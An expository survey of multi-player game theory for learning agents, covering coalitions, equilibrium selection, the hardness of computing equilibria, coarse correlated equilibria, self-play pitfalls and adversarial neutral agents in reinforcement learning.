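If the pair always chooses heads, a third player who notices can do the same and lose nothing, but if the pair copies a coin flip that the third player cannot see, every policy loses an average of 1 per game. Each member of the pair still chooses heads half the time, as in the equilibrium, so the third player can detect the coalition only by looking at both players' choices together. Against a frozen policy, the pair can do at least as well without the coin. If the policy chooses heads with probability p, it loses an average of 2(1 − p) when the pair always chooses heads and 2p when the pair always chooses tails, and one of these is always at least 1.

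### Equilibria that do not fit together

"All heads" and "all tails" are also equilibria of this game. If a player trained to play "all heads" meets two players trained to play "all tails", it loses 2 every game, although all three policies come from equilibria. This cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where each equilibrium policy guarantees a player at least the value of the game, whatever the opponent does. *Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same game at half the stakes to show that following an equilibrium does not guarantee a player an equal share of the total payoff.

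Equilibria can also differ in value, even in two-player games, if the players' interests are only partly opposed. Albrecht and colleagues give the example of Chicken, in which two drivers heading toward each other each choose whether to stay on course or leave it. If both stay, both earn 0. If one stays, that driver earns 7 and the other 2. If both leave, each earns 6. There are two equilibria in which one driver stays and the other leaves, and a third in which each stays with probability ⅓ and earns about 4.67 on average. Each driver prefers the equilibrium in which only the other leaves, but if both act on that preference, they crash. Choosing among equilibria is called equilibrium selection, and a proof that training converges to some equilibrium does not show which one it will reach.

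### Why equilibria are hard to reach

*The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, 2005) proved that finding an equilibrium in games with four or more players is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of search problems equivalent to starting at one end of a path in a graph too large to list and finding another end, which must exist. "Complete" means that an efficient algorithm for this problem could be used to solve every problem in the class efficiently. Nobody knows of such an algorithm. Later proofs extended the result to games with three players and then two.

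The two-player result concerns games that need not be zero-sum. Adding a third player who has only one action, and whose payoff is the negative of the other two players' combined payoff, turns any such game into a three-player zero-sum game. Requiring payoffs to sum to zero therefore does not make the problem easier when there are three players.

A learning rule that always reached equilibrium in a modest number of efficiently computable steps would be an efficient algorithm for finding equilibria, so such a rule probably does not exist. A rule might still converge over a very large number of steps. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, conjecture that even this is impossible if each step can be computed efficiently, unless all PPAD problems have efficient algorithms. The conjecture remains open. Convergent rules do exist when steps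 may take more computation. For example, a rule can first compute an equilibrium, which solves the whole problem, and then move straight towards it.

Not knowing the other players' payoffs can also prevent convergence to equilibrium. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) call a learning rule uncoupled if a player's adjustments depend on everyone's current policies and the player's own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. They prove that no smooth uncoupled rule converges to equilibrium in every game, even among games with only one equilibrium.

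Their finite example has three players with two actions each. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. In the basic version, all three choose each action half the time at equilibrium. The proof takes three steps:

1. Change player 3's payoffs slightly, so that player 3 is indifferent only when player 1 uses its first action 51% of the time. The new equilibrium has player 1 at 51% and the others at 50%. A rule that converges there must leave player 1 at rest at that point.
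2. Player 1's rule cannot depend on player 3's payoffs. In the basic game, it must therefore also leave player 1 at rest at 51% when the others are at 50%, although the equilibrium is now at 50%.
3. The same holds for nearby values and for the other two players, so no player's own drift from 50% produces a pull back. Mathematically, the rates at which small errors grow or shrink around the equilibrium then sum to zero. They cannot all be negative, as stable convergence requires.

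This argument does not apply to two-player zero-sum games, because a player who knows their own payoffs can work out the other player's. In a three-player zero-sum game, a player can work out only the total of the other two players' payoffs.

Learning rules that remember more about past play can reach some equilibria, but no single rule works in every game. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) studies such rules when they are uncoupled, meaning that each player learns without using the other players' payoffs. For any finite game with an isolated equilibrium that uses all the actions, some rule of this kind converges to that equilibrium from nearby starting points. But the paper also constructs two games for which any rule that learns this equilibrium in one can never learn it in the other. Independent reinforcement learners are uncoupled because they see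 only their own rewards. Training that gives one program access to all the payoffs avoids this obstacle, but the computational problem remains.

### What no-regret play reaches

In games with many players, low-regret learning leads to a weaker kind of equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a combination of actions from a known distribution and privately tells each player their own part. No player gains by disobeying if the others obey. In Chicken, the mediator can choose with equal probability among three outcomes: both drivers leave, only the first stays, or only the second stays. Each driver then earns 5 on average, more than in the equilibrium where both randomise independently. A driver told to leave expects 4 from obeying and 3.5 from staying.

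A coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) requires less than a correlated equilibrium. Players decide whether to obey the mediator before they hear its advice, and no player can gain by committing to a fixed action instead. If every player's average regret goes to zero, the frequencies of joint actions over the course of play approach the set of CCEs, because low regret means that no player would have done much better on average by always playing one fixed action. Linear programming can also find a CCE efficiently if the table of payoffs is small enough to write down.

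*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020) proves that if the players in a two-player zero-sum game each take their own action frequencies from a coarse correlated equilibrium and act independently, their policies form a Nash equilibrium. With three players, acting independently removes the correlation between any one player's two opponents, which can determine the result.

The coin game has a CCE in which players 2 and 3 copy one fair coin while player 1 tosses another. Player 1 loses an average of 1 per game and could not lose less by switching to a fixed action. Players 2 and 3 each gain an average of ½, and either would average 0 by switching to a fixed action. All three players can therefore have no regret while one steadily loses to the other two.

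A CCE gives even less protection to a policy deployed among strangers. The strangers have not agreed to follow the mediator, and there may be no mediator. The deployed agent has only its own part of a joint plan, and the plan's average payoff assumes that all the other players carry out their parts.

### Opponents drawn from a large pool

Ge and colleagues show which restrictions on opponents make it possible to guarantee an equal share, meaning a payoff of 0, in symmetric zero-sum games. If the opponents use different policies, some games have no policy that secures an equal share, even when the opponents never change their policies. If the opponents all use the same policy but can change it freely from round to round, an equal share may again be impossible to guarantee.

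If all the other players use the same fixed policy, a learner can always get an equal share. If the learner copied that policy, all the players would be identical and earn 0 by symmetry, so the best reply earns at least 0. Ge and colleagues prove that a learner using multiplicative weights approaches the best reply's payoff, with an error that shrinks as 1/√T over T games.

Random matchmaking on a large platform is close to playing against copies of the average player. With n players at a table, N possible opponents and payoffs between −1 and 1, a player's expected payoff differs between the two cases by at most 2(n − 2)²/N. For six-player games and 10,000 opponents, that is about 0.003. This bound assumes that opponents do not arrange to sit together.

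Self-play can fail even under these favourable conditions. In the half-stakes coin game, choosing each action half the time is an unstable equilibrium, because a slight excess of one action makes it the better choice for everyone. Ge and colleagues fixed two opponents who chose the first action 49% of the time. Self-play settled on the first action, which loses about 0.01 a game to these opponents, in 52 of 100 runs. In the other 48 it settled on the second, which wins about 0.01. Learning directly against the opponents found the second action every time.

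In a specially designed 30-player game, self-play always reached an equilibrium that lost 12.67 a game to the fixed opponents, while direct learning won 1. Neither method produced a robust policy in the coin game, where an exploiter controlling both opponents could take the maximum of 1 a game from every learned policy.

These examples were chosen to be unfavourable to self-play. Programs that rely mainly on self-play have reached expert or superhuman level in six-player poker, four-player mahjong and seven-player *Diplomacy*. Their records show that they do well against the opponents they met, but not that they can resist a coalition.

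### Population learning for coarse correlated equilibria

*Neural Population Learning beyond Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Liu, Marris and colleagues, 2024) extends policy-space response oracles (PSRO) to many players with a method called NeuPL-JPSRO. The method finds a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) of the meta-game and trains a new response for each player against the other players' joint mixture. One network stores every policy, so a new policy can reuse skills such as perception and movement. A penalty limits how much the older policies change as the network learns. The proof that the method converges to a CCE assumes that the network copies each new policy and preserves all the old ones exactly, but gradient training does this only approximately.

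The researchers measured the exact distance from a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) in six small games, and it fell towards zero in all of them. Only one of the six, a version of Kuhn poker, had more than two players. In the two games that were not zero-sum, the method did not reach the CCE with the highest total payoff, and the researchers could not predict which CCE it would reach.

They also trained agents for two-on-two capture-the-flag. After each round of training, they trained new exploiters for one seat while the other three players followed the mixture. The best of six exploiters found an improvement in each of the first five rounds, but not in the sixth. Exploiters trained from random networks stopped finding improvements after the third round, while those that reused the population's perception and memory layers still found some. As in the two-player experiments, training would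 therefore have seemed to converge too early if tested only with weak exploiters.

In this test, one player deviates while a teammate and both opponents keep their strategies fixed. The test does not cover two opponents who train together to beat a team, which is the more natural threat in a team game.

### When many independent learners settle

*On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* (Hussain, Leonte and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that each play a small game with every neighbour in a network. Each agent uses Q-learning and favours actions with higher estimated payoffs, and an exploration rate sets how random its choices are. If the rate is high enough, a continuous-time version of this process converges to a single quantal response equilibrium, the kind of regularised equilibrium that magnetic mirror descent reaches with a uniform magnet.

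Earlier results suggested that the required exploration grows with the number of players. Hussain and colleagues show that it depends instead on how the players are connected and how far their interests depart from pairwise zero-sum. In one cyclic game with 15 agents, an exploration rate above 2 is enough if the agents form a ring, and this threshold does not rise for larger rings. If every agent plays every other, the guarantee requires a rate above 14. In a network of pairwise zero-sum games, any positive rate is enough.

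Higher exploration rates make agents choose worse actions more often. At a rate of 2, an agent chooses an action that earns 1 less than the best action about 61% as often as it chooses the best one. At a rate of 14, this rises to about 93%. Hussain and colleagues therefore lowered the rates in steps until learning stopped converging, which brought the agents closer to a Nash equilibrium in simulations. The theory covers tabular agents in games with no changing state, so it does not extend to deep reinforcement learning.

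Strong exploration avoids the selection problem by leaving only one equilibrium, but it does not prevent coalitions. In the coin game, it leads all three players to choose heads or tails with equal probability, and two players who coordinate to make the same choice still take 1 per game from the third.

### Neutral agents as exploiters

A victim can also lose because of agents that are not its opponents. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained neutral units in *StarCraft II* combat tasks and neutral cars in a driving simulator. These agents share the victim's environment but take no part in its task. During training, they are rewarded when the victim suffers damage or takes longer to finish.

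| Task | Victim's success without attack | With attack |
|---|---|---|
| One marine against one | 100% | 4% |
| One colossus against 30 zerglings | 100% | 10% |
| Eight marines against eight | 95% | 8% |
| Mixed army of ten against ten | 96% | 0% |
| Motorway driving | 100% | 12% |
| Road junction | 72% | 28% |

These figures do not show whether the cause was learned deception or simple obstruction. Either way, training against the expected opponents had not prepared the victims for a third party.

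Peng and colleagues then retrained a victim against three fixed attackers. Its success rate rose from 0% to 80% under attack but fell from 95% to 35% without one. PATROL, the defence designed for two-player games, worked better in the one-marine task, with 82% success under attack and 98% without. When the researchers retrained the attackers and changed their number, success under attack fell to 38%. Because they made both changes together, it is unclear how much of the fall came from the number of attackers. Peng and colleagues point out that PATROL's assumptions, including one known attacker in a zero-sum game, no longer held.

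### What a robustness claim can mean

In games with more than two players, anyone who claims that a policy is robust has to state which players may change their behaviour. This choice can completely change the result, even when the policy is a fair coin flip in the three-player game.

| Who may deviate | Fair coin's worst average result | Matching test |
|---|---|---|
| One player, while the other keeps tossing a fair coin | 0 | Train one exploiter and freeze everyone else |
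| Both other players together | −1 | Train both as a team that gains when the victim loses |
| Two independent players who each choose heads 40–60% of the time | −0.04 | Search for the worst pair within these limits |

The claim about one deviator is closest to Nash equilibrium, but Nash equilibrium limits only the deviator's gain, and robustness requires a limit on how much the victim can lose.

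If all the other players act as one player whose only aim is to make the victim lose, the game becomes two-player and zero-sum. It then has a value, so the optimum is well defined again. In the coin game that value is −1, and the fair coin achieves it. No policy can guarantee more, so losing 1 to a coalition is not evidence of a flaw in the policy. In card games, the value also depends on whether the coalition's members can see each other's cards.

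This standard may be too pessimistic for a policy that will mostly meet unconnected strangers. A claim about a stated set of opponents can be more realistic, but it holds only for that set. The claim has to specify how many agents there are, what they can observe, and whether they can coordinate or keep learning. For example, PATROL's success rate was 82% for one set of attackers and 38% for another.
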